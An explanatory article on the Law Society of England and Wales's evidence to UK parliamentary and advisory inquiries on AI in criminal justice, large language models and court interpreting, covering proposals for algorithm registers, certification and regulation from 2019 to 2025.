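# The Law Society of England and Wales: evidence to parliamentary inquiries on AI and justice technology

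## The Law Society, committee evidence and the 2019 report on algorithms in criminal justice

The Law Society of England and Wales is the professional body for solicitors, the lawyers who advise clients directly, prepare their cases and often represent them in the lower courts. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own law societies. Part of the Law Society's job is to present the profession's view of the law to ministers and Parliament. Since 2018 this work has included the artificial intelligence that police forces use to predict crime, lawyers use to help with research and drafting, and public bodies use to make decisions about people.

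The Solicitors Regulation Authority, not the Law Society, regulates solicitors day to day. It writes the professional rules, authorises people and firms to practise, and acts against those who break the rules. The Law Society once both represented and regulated solicitors, and the Legal Services Act 2007 obliged it to keep the two roles separate. Its evidence to committees on how solicitors should use AI is therefore advocacy, and any binding rule on the subject would normally come from the regulator.

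The Law Society's members have different interests in AI. Commercial firms buy it to review contracts, and some advise the companies that build it. Criminal defence and immigration solicitors act for people whom an algorithm may have marked as a risk. Brett Dixon reflected both groups' interests when, as vice president of the Law Society, he said that he saw great promise in AI for people who struggle to get legal help, provided that it comes with proper protections, New Law Journal reported. Members also have a financial interest in how AI is regulated. A right to challenge automated decisions protects the public but also creates work for solicitors, and light rules on lawtech (technology used to deliver or support legal services) suit the firms that invest in it. These interests do not make the Law Society's arguments wrong, but the arguments carry more weight when a witness with different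 interests, such as a police force or a civil liberties group, confirms the facts behind them.

### How a committee inquiry works

A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject and reports to its House; a joint committee has members of both Houses. An inquiry usually opens with a call for evidence, which sets out the committee's questions and a deadline, and anyone may respond. A submission that the committee accepts and publishes becomes written evidence, with a reference code that combines letters for the inquiry and a number for the submission. Readers can use the code to find a document cited in a footnote. For example, *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (Veale, 2019), the Law Society report discussed below, draws on Peter Sommer's submission to a Lords inquiry into forensic science and gives its code, FRS0009, in the footnote.

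The committee then invites a much smaller number of witnesses to answer questions in person. It publishes this oral evidence as a transcript, often in an uncorrected version first. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) is one such transcript. On 17 December 2025, Janis Wong, a policy adviser on data and technology law at the Law Society, appeared beside a lawyer from the law reform charity JUSTICE and a barrister from Garden Court Chambers for questions 34 to 44 of the inquiry. Readers can learn things from hearings that they can't learn from written submissions, because members can press a witness on the weak part of an argument.

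The committee's members then agree a report with conclusions and recommendations, which cites written evidence by code and oral evidence by question number in its footnotes. The government publishes a response, normally due within two months, but the recommendations do not bind it. Finally, the House may debate the report, sometimes years later. Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022) records peers discussing, in May 2022, work that a Lords committee had begun with a report in 2018.

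A footnote to the Law Society in a committee's report shows that the committee read the submission and found a use for it, whereas an inquiry can receive far more evidence than its report cites. However, committees sometimes cite submissions only for background facts, as an example of a common view, or to disagree with them. Even when the footnote is beside a recommendation, the members may have held that opinion before the call for evidence, or several other witnesses may have urged the same thing. Crediting the submission with the recommendation requires stronger evidence, such as a detail or wording that came only from the Law Society, or a passage in which the committee names the Law Society's proposal and adopts it.

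### The Technology and Law Policy Commission

The Law Society launched its own investigation, the Technology and Law Policy Commission, in June 2018, before the inquiries covered in later sections. It had three commissioners: Sylvie Delacroix, a law professor; Sofia Olhede, a statistician; and Christina Blacklaws, a solicitor who was the Law Society's president by the time the commission reported. The commission originally planned to examine the whole justice system, and Delacroix's first concerns, reported in Legal Futures' *Ethical risks of using algorithms in justice system under spotlight*, were about divorce and employment cases. The commission later narrowed its report to criminal justice, reasoning that decisions there affect individuals so seriously.

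The commission copied the method of a parliamentary inquiry, holding four public evidence sessions, interviewing more than 75 experts and reading more than 82 submissions. The contributors included the chief constable of Durham, the facial recognition supplier NEC, the campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch, and an official from the Canadian government's Treasury Board. The commission lacked a parliamentary committee's standing, since the government did not have to respond to it and the president of the Law Society, which had set it up, was one of the commissioners. The report, with Michael Veale as lead author, came out in June 2019. The Law Society's website lists it under a slightly different title, *Algorithm use in the criminal justice system report*.

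The commission defined algorithms broadly, from hand-written rules that work like a flowchart to machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past data. Its best documented case is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary built with the University of Cambridge. The tool is a "random forest", which combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a different version of the data, to classify an arrested person as at low, medium or high risk of reoffending. Its makers trained it on 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, using 34 predictors. The aim was to let people in the middle band enter a four-month programme instead of facing prosecution. Critics objected to the use of postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, and of data bought from the credit reference company Experian.

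South Wales Police got 2,632 matches from an early deployment of live facial recognition around a Champions League match, and 3% of them were correct. Kent Police had used PredPol, an American product that forecasts where crime will happen, for five years. The commission also looked at the scores that prisons and probation services give offenders, and at the extraction of data from suspects' and victims' phones.

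Nobody could tell the commission how widely algorithms were used, and no central record existed. In 2016, academics sent freedom of information requests to every UK police force and found that 14% reported some algorithmic analysis of intelligence. Liberty sent 90 requests in 2018 and got 14 positive answers. The Law Society compiled a public map from such partial information, and its *Mapping algorithms in the justice system* also covers a tool that sorted visa applications by risk, about which little was public.

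The commission therefore proposed a national register of algorithmic systems in criminal justice, the proposal that later committees would return to most often. Veale specified that each entry would describe the system in a standard format, including any audits for transparency and discrimination and the operating procedures that staff follow, and would identify the datasets used to train and test it. The register would also cover systems that use no personal data. This matters because a tool that predicts burglaries by street may process no personal data when an officer consults it, and so fall outside much of data protection law while still determining which neighbourhoods get patrols. The commission suggested that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a new government advisory body, might run the register, and left the threshold for inclusion to a public consultation. The threshold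 was an important question to leave open, because a low one would fill the register with simple tools such as spreadsheets, while a high one would give police forces an incentive to understate what their tools do.

The commission's second demand was that the lawful basis of every system "must be clear and explicitly declared in advance". The argument draws on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and lets the state interfere with it only "in accordance with the law", meaning under rules that people can find and whose effects they can reasonably foresee. The Home Office cited the Data Protection Act 2018, a code of practice on surveillance cameras and general human rights principles as the basis for its facial recognition trials, but none of these dealt specifically with facial recognition. The commission did not declare the trials unlawful or ask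 for a ban, and it thought that how permissive the law should be was broadly a matter for Parliament.

The Law Society looked mainly to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, for enforcement. It thought the Commissioner needed more money to examine systems proactively instead of mostly reacting. It also wanted the government to have the Commissioner write a code of practice for algorithms in criminal justice under section 128 of the Data Protection Act. Such a code has more legal force than guidance but less than statute. Breaking it does not by itself make a police force liable, but a court must take the code into account where it is relevant.

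The commission was blunter about procurement. A deputy chief constable of South Wales had described his force's facial recognition software as arriving in "a sealed box". The commission objected that a supplier who decides how to define the problem, or which errors to accept to avoid others, is making policy. It argued that public bodies should never outsource those choices, and that a statutory code with real enforcement should govern what they buy. Some press accounts went further than the text. According to UKAuthority's *Law Society commission identifies ‘window of opportunity’ for algorithm-based justice*, the commission wanted a statutory register and a duty on public bodies to own their software. Its list of recommendations includes a statutory procurement code and a non-statutory register, but no duty to own software.

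The weakest part of the package is probably explanation. The commission said that every system must be able to explain its individual decisions, yet one of its witnesses, the barrister Matthew Lavy, had warned that a strict rule of this kind would exclude most machine learning then in use. The commission itself doubted that individual explanation rights would do much for a defendant facing the state with dwindling legal aid, and put its main hopes in public oversight. (Legal aid pays solicitors, so the interest noted earlier is at work here too, though the point about defendants stands without it.)

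### The report as a source: the 2020 review of public standards

The first substantial test of the commission's influence came from outside Parliament. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020), by the Committee on Standards in Public Life under its chair, Lord Evans of Weardale, draws on the Law Society's report at least four times. The committee advises the prime minister, who appoints its members, and is not a parliamentary committee. It submits evidence to select committees as an outside body, as in its *Submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry on Large Language Models* (2023).

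Lord Evans's committee quoted the Law Society's recommendation on lawful basis and wrote that it should apply to "the public sector in general". The committee then made its own recommendation that every public body should publish a statement of how its use of AI complies with the law before deploying it.

Even so, the idea had other sources. On the previous page, the committee quoted Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, attacking attempts to "cobble together" an implied legal basis for such technology, and Yeung had also given evidence to the Law Society. At least a dozen people contributed to both inquiries. Blacklaws met the standards committee, and a Law Society colleague, Alexandra Cardenas, sat at one of its roundtables days before the Law Society published its report. In a field this small, the same argument reaches a committee by several routes, and a footnote records one of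 them. Universities have their own reasons to overlook this. Northumbria University's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, an entry in a research database, lists evidence quoted and a publication cited in the 2020 review under "impact".

The Committee on Standards in Public Life cited the Law Society's proposal for a register but rejected it. The Committee initially thought the register could extend beyond criminal justice "if a sensible threshold is set", and reported that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was interested in overseeing it. It later concluded that a central register would be a huge bureaucratic task, that existing registers of procurement data were incomplete and hard to search, and that people would look for such information on the website of the body concerned. It recommended guidelines on disclosure instead.

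The objections about cost and usability are fair, but the Law Society's commission had found that no one had an overall view, and guidelines that leave publication to each body do not provide one. The government took fifteen months to publish its *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021). Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* reported that by 2022 a Lords committee was proposing a mandatory register for the public sector, built on a transparency standard that the government was then piloting.

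## Evidence on police and justice technology, 2021 to 2022

The Justice and Home Affairs Committee, which proposed the mandatory register, is a Lords select committee formed in April 2021. Its first formal report was on technology. Its chair, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Hamwee, later admitted that the members had known little about the subject at the start and that some tuition had left them terrified. They opened the inquiry in May 2021 to examine new technologies in "the application of the law", meaning finding, deterring, rehabilitating and punishing people who break it. They looked mostly at policing because the evidence led them there, as Hamwee explained in the debate in Hansard's *Technology Rules* (2022).

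On 22 July 2021 the committee published its call for written evidence and sent it to more than 300 potentially interested parties. It received 55 submissions and heard 20 witnesses, according to *The inquiry and the Committee’s work* in the final report. Marion Oswald, an associate professor at Northumbria Law School, advised the members. They also attended a meeting of the West Midlands ethics committee, which examines the local police force's technology projects.

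The hearings had begun a month before the call. The Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021) lists Sylvie Delacroix among the first witnesses in its transcript of 22 June. She had been a commissioner for the Law Society's 2019 report on algorithms in criminal justice, but she appeared as a professor at Birmingham, not for the Law Society. The Law Society positions compared below with the committee's recommendations come from that report, not from the inquiry.

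### The tools, and whose evidence described them

The committee divided the technology into tools that store and search data, tools that analyse data for patterns, and tools that use past data to predict risk for a person or a place. It took these categories from written evidence by two researchers, Miri Zilka and Adrian Weller, and a detective sergeant, Laurence Cartwright. *The rapid deployment of new technologies*, the part of the report that sets out the categories, gives examples that differ widely in how serious their consequences could be. Police bodies in the eastern region had a bot that ran procedural checks on vetting enquiries and passed the key facts to an officer, who made the decision. The Serious Fraud Office had used machine learning to pre-screen thousands of documents, which it thought saved up to two years compared with manual work. A Home Office algorithm flagged marriage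 applications as possible shams, which could start an investigation.

The list also includes Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool. The Law Society's commission had examined it closely in 2019, but the committee cites written evidence from the campaign group Liberty, and no footnote in that passage cites the Law Society. The sham marriage example came from Public Law Project, a legal charity, and the vetting bot from the police bodies themselves. This is slight evidence against the Law Society's influence. It also slightly supports the Law Society's case, because police forces and civil liberties groups, whose interests differ from those of solicitors, described the same kinds of tools that its commission had found.

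Hamwee explained the committee's worry about prediction using the example of an estate with a lot of recorded crime. Police send officers there, and the officers detect more crime than they would in a place with fewer patrols. The data then show a higher crime rate on the estate, so police send officers back based on the next prediction. One witness described the result as turning data about poor people into "prediction tools about poor people".

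Kingsley Napley (2022), a law firm, wrote that the mayor of London ordered a review of the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, a database of people whom the force linked to gangs, after concerns that it included people who posed little or no risk. According to press reports, the names of about a thousand young black men were then removed.

### What the committee recommended

The Justice and Home Affairs Committee (2022) published *Technology rules?* on 30 March 2022 as HL Paper 180. The report is best known for describing "a new Wild West" in which technology had developed faster than public awareness and the law, but its recommendations are more careful than that phrase suggests.

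The committee based its proposed register on the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, which ministers had announced in November 2021 in a statement in Hansard (2021). Public bodies could use this template, later renamed the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), to publish details of their algorithmic tools. Its use was voluntary. SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022) reported that the committee wanted to make participation compulsory, with penalties for incomplete entries. The duty would cover every advanced algorithm used in the application of the law that has direct or indirect implications for individuals. Hamwee said the completed forms would amount to a register, which a new national body would oversee.

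The Law Society's commission proposed a non-statutory register in 2019 but left open which systems were important enough to include. The committee's criteria for inclusion depend on the words "indirect" and "advanced". "Indirect" should cover tools that forecast crime by place without naming anyone, which the Law Society had also wanted to include. "Advanced" excludes the simplest software, though a reluctant force could still call its tool simple. Penalties help only if someone other than the force can check that description.

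In 2020, the Committee on Standards in Public Life rejected a central register as a huge bureaucratic task. Starting from an existing form also answers part of that objection because each public body would write its own entries, though finding the bodies that had written none would be harder.

The national body, the committee's most ambitious proposal, would have done that job. The members had counted 30 bodies and programmes with some role in the field, and Hamwee thought it unsurprising that police forces did not know where to look for guidance. The committee wanted a single independent statutory body with its own budget. Parliament would set general principles in an Act, and ministers would set minimum standards in regulations, which they can change more quickly than an Act. The body would test products against those standards before anyone used them and could refuse to certify them.

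Hamwee compared the certificate to the kitemark that the British Standards Institution gives to consumer products. The 43 police forces of England and Wales would still choose their own tools, but from a certified list. A certificate would not establish that a particular use was lawful, and each force would still have to judge whether a deployment was necessary and proportionate. The standards were to cover tools' performance "in the context of their use", because a tool can be accurate in one city and perform poorly in another where the population or the records differ.

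In 2019 the Law Society had wanted the Information Commissioner to examine systems and write a code of practice, and a statutory code to govern what public bodies buy. It had not proposed a certifier. Both its scheme and the committee's certification scheme address the problem that the buyer often knows less than the seller. Hamwee said that the committee had heard "horror stories" about sales pitches to police officers and about one-sided contracts. When the members tried to get a standard contract to see who owned the data that went into a product and came out of it, commercial confidentiality hindered them. A procurement code sets out what officers should ask suppliers, whereas under certification specialists can ask once on behalf of 43 forces, so the committee's scheme looks stronger on this point.

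The committee also wanted impact assessments, which examine how a particular use of a tool affects the people concerned. *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* had shown in 2020 that a force's own assessment can be inadequate. The Court of Appeal found the force's data protection impact assessment for live facial recognition deficient. It also ruled that the force's use of the technology breached the right to private life because it was not in accordance with the law, and that the force had failed in its duty to consider equality. The Law Society's commission had questioned the legal basis of such trials a year before the ruling, without calling them unlawful.

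The committee urged the government only to consider what level of candour it should require from police forces about new technology. In the health service, a duty of candour obliges organisations to tell patients when something has gone wrong with their care. A similar duty for police could oblige a force to volunteer what happened when officers used a tool, whereas a register shows the public only that the tool exists.

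The Law Society of Scotland's *Peers warn of risks from unregulated justice system AI* (2022) noted that the list also included local ethics committees and mandatory training for users. The argument for training starts from a weakness in data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The then home secretary had assured the committee that a human would always make decisions about humans. Hamwee replied that clicking a button is not a decision if the person clicking believes the computer is always right. An officer who does not understand a tool can't tell when it has made a mistake.

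Lawyers need training for a similar reason. A solicitor has to know that an algorithm has altered evidence, for example by enhancing an image, before asking for documentation or an expert evaluation. The committee saw such evidence as a serious risk to fair trials and wanted it to be precisely documented and evaluated by experts. The Law Society's commission had raised a related difficulty in 2019, when it doubted that a right to an explanation would do much for a defendant with little legal aid.

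The Law Society was not alone in proposing a register and certification. Public Law Project's *Evidence submission on new technologies and the application of the law* (2021) proposed both a public register of high-risk AI systems and certificates to show that a system met regulatory standards. Hamwee described the committee's conclusions as very much in line with other recent work.

### The Bar Council's evidence

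The Bar Council represented about 17,000 barristers, the lawyers who specialise in court advocacy, in England and Wales when it answered the call for evidence in September 2021. Its IT panel wrote the submission, *Inquiry into new technologies and the application of the law*, and answered all ten of the committee's questions. The panel interpreted "technology" very broadly, including email, word processing and remote hearings. It wrote that remote hearings had kept courts open to many people during the pandemic but had shut out others who lacked a good connection or the skills to use one.

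The two professional bodies differed most on procurement. The Law Society's commission had made it a central issue in 2019, whereas the Bar Council declined to advise on it because the subject was outside its expertise. The difference is understandable, since barristers mostly encounter a tool when its output reaches a courtroom, while the commission had spent a year questioning suppliers and police officers. But it left the committee without the Bar Council's help on procurement, which Hamwee thought deserved a lot of attention.

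The Bar Council set a stricter condition than the Law Society. It wanted no new technology used without evidence that it was "safe, secure and beneficial to the justice system and its users". The Law Society's main condition in 2019 had been a lawful basis, declared in advance. A tool can meet either condition without meeting the other, since a force may have clear legal authority to use software that does not work. The committee's certificate is closer to the Bar Council's condition, and its requirement that forces judge each deployment is closer to the Law Society's.

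The Bar Council was more tentative about who should enforce the rules. It described oversight by ministers as not very effective and not independent, and concluded that an independent regulator "may be necessary". Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data, would continue to enforce the rules in their areas. The Law Society had been more certain in 2019 that the Commissioner was the right enforcer, but the committee went further than either body.

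The Bar Council also argued that new laws will have little impact if the existing framework is ineffective, because few people can afford to go to court to enforce the law. The same objection applies to the statutory codes that the Law Society favoured, since a court can consider them only after somebody brings a case. Certification at least partly avoids this problem because the check happens before the tool can harm anyone.

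The submission is partly self-interested, because the Bar Council wanted the professional bodies (itself, the Law Society and the body for legal executives) to help design and adapt justice technology. It argued, fairly, that designers who do not know the justice system will miss things. It pointed to the Post Office cases, in which courts convicted people on evidence from a faulty IT system.

### The government's reply

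The Home Office had welcomed the inquiry, and its written evidence (NTL0055) began from the public's expectation that the government would help police make the best use of technology against serious harm. Kit Malthouse, the policing minister, told the committee that he was "very excited" about AI in policing. At his hearing on 12 January 2022, he took questions 99 to 111 (transcript in Justice and Home Affairs Committee, *New technologies and the application of the law*, 2022). When Lord Hunt of Wirral asked at question 107 whether he would be keeping a careful eye on it all, the minister replied, "That is a very good question which I will have to think about," and added that the government had some brakes and levers it could pull.

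Hamwee later answered several arguments against new rules. One was that regulation might stifle innovation, and she replied that people trust a product more when they know it has met a standard, which helps the producer. Another was that police forces should be free to make their own decisions, but she noted that all 43 apply the same law. She found it overdefensive to argue that elected police and crime commissioners were there to make sure that forces respected human rights. The last argument was that people could always go to court, but she pointed out that a case takes determination and money and that a judgment on one case is not a systematic evaluation. This answer seems the strongest, because *Bridges* settled one force's use of one technology and took a claimant willing to pursue the police as far as the Court of Appeal.

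The UK government's *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"* (2022) came out on 23 June, within three months of the report. In a *Letter dated 6 July 2022*, Hamwee told Priti Patel, the home secretary, that the committee was "disheartened" by the reaction to recommendations it had meant to be constructive. Hamwee later said she had picked the strongest word she could courteously use. The committee thought the government was more satisfied with the current position than the evidence justified. By the November debate, the transparency standard was still voluntary and Hamwee was still asking for a national body.

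### The debate of 28 November 2022

Peers debated the report in Grand Committee, which sits away from the main chamber. Six days earlier, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, had hosted a workshop on the findings. Hamwee cited the workshop as further proof that others in the field agreed with the committee.

Lord Hunt, a Conservative and a partner in the commercial law firm DAC Beachcroft, expressed both of the interests that divide the Law Society's members. He said that clients were pressing firms like his to use AI, and he welcomed the savings. He was much less comfortable with what police forces were buying. His dealings with a police and crime commissioner had not reassured him. He thought that commissioners lacked the expertise to hold a force to account and, given the turnout at some of their elections, the authority as well. Experts had repeatedly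 told the committee that people can "game" algorithms, which made him wonder whether algorithms could ever be fit for use in a justice system.

Baroness Primarolo, a Labour member of the committee, complained that 43 police forces were each taking their own approach, mostly in isolation, and that the public could not see any evaluations they did. The Law Society had made almost the same criticism three years earlier, when Christina Blacklaws, its president in 2019, said that police, prisons and border forces were "innovating in silos", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Law Society calls for oversight of use of algorithms in justice system*. Primarolo's models for a remedy were the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses whether medicines work well enough for the health service to pay for them, and the fertility regulator, which weighs what is medically possible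 against what is ethically acceptable. Both analogies are limited. Medicines reach their assessors with trial data, but Primarolo had complained that evaluations of police technology were rare.

Lord Hope, a former Supreme Court judge, described a case in which two juries, the second at a retrial, convicted a man on recognition evidence that the defence said was mistaken. Nobody in that case had suggested that the evidence was manipulated, but software that can alter evidence adds that possibility. Lord Hope supported three of the recommendations because he thought the defence must be able to challenge such material.

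Lord Sharpe of Epsom, replying for the Home Office, called the report "thoughtful and insightful".

### The register and the national body since 2022

Public Law Project, a charity, was the first to build something like the missing register. In January 2023 it told the Commons Science and Technology Committee that its researchers had found more than forty automated systems in government and that it would publish the details as the *Tracking Automated Government* register (Public Law Project, 2023). Two years later it was still directing MPs to the register in a briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill (Public Law Project, 2025). The list is useful, but a charity can include only the systems it finds out about, and it can't penalise a department that withholds information.

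In its February 2024 response to the consultation on its AI white paper, the government said it would require all government departments to use the ATRS and would extend it across the wider public sector over time. This gave the committee part of what it had asked for, but the requirement applied first to Whitehall departments. It covers a Home Office tool for marriage applications but not a risk assessment tool that a police force buys for itself, although police forces had been the committee's main concern.

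In the same response, the government departed from the committee's proposal on regulation. JUSTICE and Public Law Project (2024) welcomed the government's commitment to five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and get redress. The government left existing regulators to apply these principles in their own fields, so no single body would have the power to refuse certificates.

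In February 2025 the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones took a private member's bill on public authorities' algorithms to its last stage in the Lords. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2025), he argued that automated decisions in the public sector still needed more transparency, stronger safeguards and human oversight. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. The idea of a dedicated regulator returned after his bill, in a 2026 call for an AI regulator.

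## Evidence on large language models and court interpreting, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt. It examined how these models would develop over the next three years and what ministers and regulators should do about them. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. It published its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (HL Paper 54), on 2 February 2024.

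The Law Society did not give evidence. Neither it nor the Bar Council appears in the report's appendix, which lists every witness. The committee heard about the legal profession from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, one of ten regulators it had written to, and from Arnav Joshi of the commercial law firm Clifford Chance, who spoke in the session on copyright. But the committee did cite a document that the Law Society had written for the government in June 2023, a month before the inquiry opened.

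### The response to the AI white paper

The Law Society's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* answered the white paper of March 2023, in which the government set out five principles for AI but did not plan to put them into statute. The Law Society wanted both flexible principles and firm legislation. The legislation would define "high-risk contexts" and "dangerous capabilities", according to SCL's *Law Society says that legal sector must play an integral role* (2023). Contexts are uses of AI, such as deciding an asylum claim, and capabilities are what a model can do, whoever uses it.

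The Law Society asked for a clear definition of which tasks and decisions in legal services humans should handle and which they can delegate to technology. According to the summary in its *AI and lawtech policy*, lawyers could then benefit fully from new tools. But much legal work doesn't divide neatly into these two categories. If an LLM drafts a witness statement and a solicitor skims it before sending it to the client, the task is partly human and partly delegated, and what matters is how carefully the solicitor read the draft.

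The Law Society had raised this difficulty in another setting. In the same response, it complained that the law did not clearly define "meaningful human intervention", a phrase central to the rules on automated decisions. It gave such gaps as the main reason why people harmed by AI had no adequate way to challenge it or get redress, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain urged not to diverge from EU on AI*. It also wanted strong regulation of who is liable when AI causes harm.

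### What the Lords committee did with the response

In a passage on safety tests for the most powerful models, the committee observed that large technology companies were themselves leading many of the calls for more testing. It then quoted the Law Society, which supported combining adaptable regulation with firmer requirements. The committee also cited Baoli Zhao, an AI entrepreneur, who thought the white paper should have given more consideration to mandatory compliance testing, and Martin Hosken, who worked in the industry. Hosken warned against over-regulation but suggested mandatory impact assessments and heavier auditing as options.

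The committee also recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. The government would see the results and have powers to suspend a model's release or order its recall.

The Law Society seems to have contributed little to this recommendation. The committee mainly argued that voluntary agreements with AI companies would not last, because the upheaval at OpenAI in late 2023 had shown that the people with whom ministers make agreements can change suddenly. It added that the UK had no testing agreements with Chinese companies, and that it was unclear who could compel a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. The committee did not cite the Law Society for any of these points.

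The recommendation also covers only half of what the Law Society had asked for. The committee thought capability was probably the best criterion for choosing which models to test, although the hardest to apply. Under that criterion, an LLM with modest capabilities that invents a precedent in an asylum appeal would probably not be tested, because the danger comes from where it is used. The Law Society's proposal for firm rules on high-risk contexts could have covered that case.

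The committee heard that liability is hard to assign when many companies build, adapt and use the same model. Zoë Webster of BT feared that her company would be held responsible for faults in a model without knowing what data had gone into it or how it had been tested. A law firm that buys an LLM is in a similar position. Microsoft replied that developers cannot guard against uses they cannot see. The committee concluded that developers bear some responsibility, and asked the government to have the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, examine liability across the supply chain.

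The Law Society had also suggested a review by the Law Commission or the government, but its proposal concerned crimes. The committee attributed the idea of a referral on liability to John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, who had suggested it for companies that customise other companies' models. The evidence does not support crediting the Law Society with the recommendation on liability.

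The Law Society's plan for legal services would need someone to enforce the line between human and delegated tasks in solicitors' work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority was the obvious candidate but was poorly equipped for the job. The committee's table of regulators' staff shows that the authority had three data scientists and nobody working on AI governance, with its future staffing under review. Regulators commonly lacked the expertise to carry out technical audits. The committee supported having the existing regulator in each field deal with AI, but only if regulators had enough money and power. It wanted the main ones to have standard powers to demand information and carry out audits, backed by meaningful sanctions.

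### Copyright and the government's reply

The committee disagreed most sharply with ministers over copyright. The Law Society had addressed copyright separately, in a response to the Information Commissioner's Office on training AI on text collected from websites. The Society asked that such data be used responsibly and ethically, and that the regulator consider intellectual property as well as data protection.

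The legal dispute concerns how developers build an LLM. They collect text, often with software that copies it from websites, and break it into short sequences called tokens. The finished model contains statistical patterns from the text and may not hold the works themselves. But the process can involve temporary copies, and witnesses disagreed about whether the exceptions in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 cover them. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property lawyer at Brunel University London, argued that the exceptions were too narrow. Microsoft maintained that mining works it had lawful public access to did not infringe copyright, and OpenAI told the members that nobody could train a leading model without copyrighted material.

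The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee agreed with the rights holders that it was unfair for companies to profit from other people's work without permission or payment, whatever the courts decided about the detail. Rob Sherman of Meta expected the litigation to take a decade or more, which the committee treated as a reason for the government to act. It asked ministers to publish their view of the law and to prepare any necessary legislation if talks on a voluntary code had failed by spring 2024. It also wanted the code to let rights holders check training data for their own work.

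The government published its response on 2 May 2024, three months after the report. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, replied the same day. Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs* reported that the committee called the government's position on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and pressed it to make competition in the AI market an explicit policy aim. The list of letters in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* shows that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, answered on 16 May and that Stowell was still writing to the department at the end of October. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that the Lords debated the report on 21 November.

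### Richard Miller on machine interpreting

A month before that debate, on 23 October 2024, the Law Society's head of justice, Richard Miller, answered peers' questions about AI at the first public hearing of an inquiry into court interpreters. He appeared with two barristers from the Bar Council, Susan Grocott KC and Philip Stott. The transcript is the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Interpreting and Translation Services in the Courts* (2024).

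Most of the hearing was about human interpreters. The Ministry of Justice hires them through private companies, mainly thebigword, and deals with 17,000 bookings a month in more than 150 languages, according to the House of Lords Library's *Interpreting and language services in the courts* (2025). Stott thought the quality of interpreting had fallen in all areas. Miller blamed low legal aid rates for driving away some of the better interpreters. He also described confusion over who books interpreters: the police for a first hearing in a criminal case, the court for a defendant after that, and the prosecution or the defence for its own witnesses.

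Lord Mott then asked what technology could do. Miller saw one clear use for AI, in court interpreting, where it could in theory be a valuable tool because a machine would not interject. Court interpreters have to translate counsel's questions and witnesses' answers exactly, without explaining or summarising, and Stott had complained that this skill was in decline.

His reservations were practical. Court proceedings contain a lot of technical language, and he did not know where developers would find the data to train a system on it. The translation would have to be exact, with no paraphrasing. Without a human interpreter, courts would also lose one of the existing checks that people have understood each other. He thought it unrealistic to expect cutting-edge technology in courts that had little prospect of investment, and he expected any realistic use to come in the medium to long term.

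Miller tied his doubts to "the state of AI today", and those about vocabulary and precision weaken as the models improve, but the doubt about investment remains. Stott estimated that courtroom technology fell short 10% to 20% of the time, partly because of where the microphones were, and even a better model cannot translate speech that the microphones don't pick up. Grocott put the failure rate higher in the family courts and described trailing cables under masking tape.

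The human check is weaker than Miller's answer implies. Stott recalled a case that depended on the Pashto word "dard", which can mean "pain" or "problem". The interpreter chose the wrong meaning, and the mistake came to light only because someone else in the room spoke Pashto. When an interpreter whispers to a defendant in the dock, there is often no usable recording to check later. A machine that produced a written transcript could at least give another speaker something to check. Stott wanted any translation technology to have an auditable process.

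Grocott warned that an AI system might breach confidentiality by reusing sensitive information from a case for other purposes, whereas Miller did not raise privacy or bias. Grocott saw no role for AI in her own work with families, where questions can be intimate and some words have no equivalent. She said Pashto, for example, has no word for menstruation.

This frustrated Lord Willis of Knaresborough, who told the witnesses he felt "really depressed". He argued that existing AI could already handle many languages at a simple level, and that human interpreters had many of the same defects as AI. He asked how much the two professional bodies had investigated the technology. Miller replied that the Law Society's 21st Century Justice project included work on AI, still at a very early stage, and that the Society regarded AI as "an essential part of the future legal landscape". He did not think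 the work was ready to send to the committee. Because he cited no trial of machine interpreting, his evidence is best read as an informed list of things to test.

### What the committee and the ministry concluded

The committee published *Lost in translation?* on 24 March 2025. It found that interpreting in the courts was not working efficiently and posed a significant risk to the administration of justice. It agreed with all three witnesses that poor court technology was holding back remote interpreting, and added that the technology also left the system unprepared for newer tools. The committee wanted faster progress than Miller did. It asked the Ministry of Justice to pilot AI tools and to produce, within six months, a funded plan for introducing them into public service interpreting.

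The ministry rejected the finding of significant risk. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, reported in *Government response to the Public Services Committee's report on Interpreting services* (2025) that the service had met 96% of requests in the last quarter of 2024. Complaints about interpreters' quality came to about 0.01% of completed bookings, and the ministry knew of no miscarriage of justice that bad interpreting had caused.

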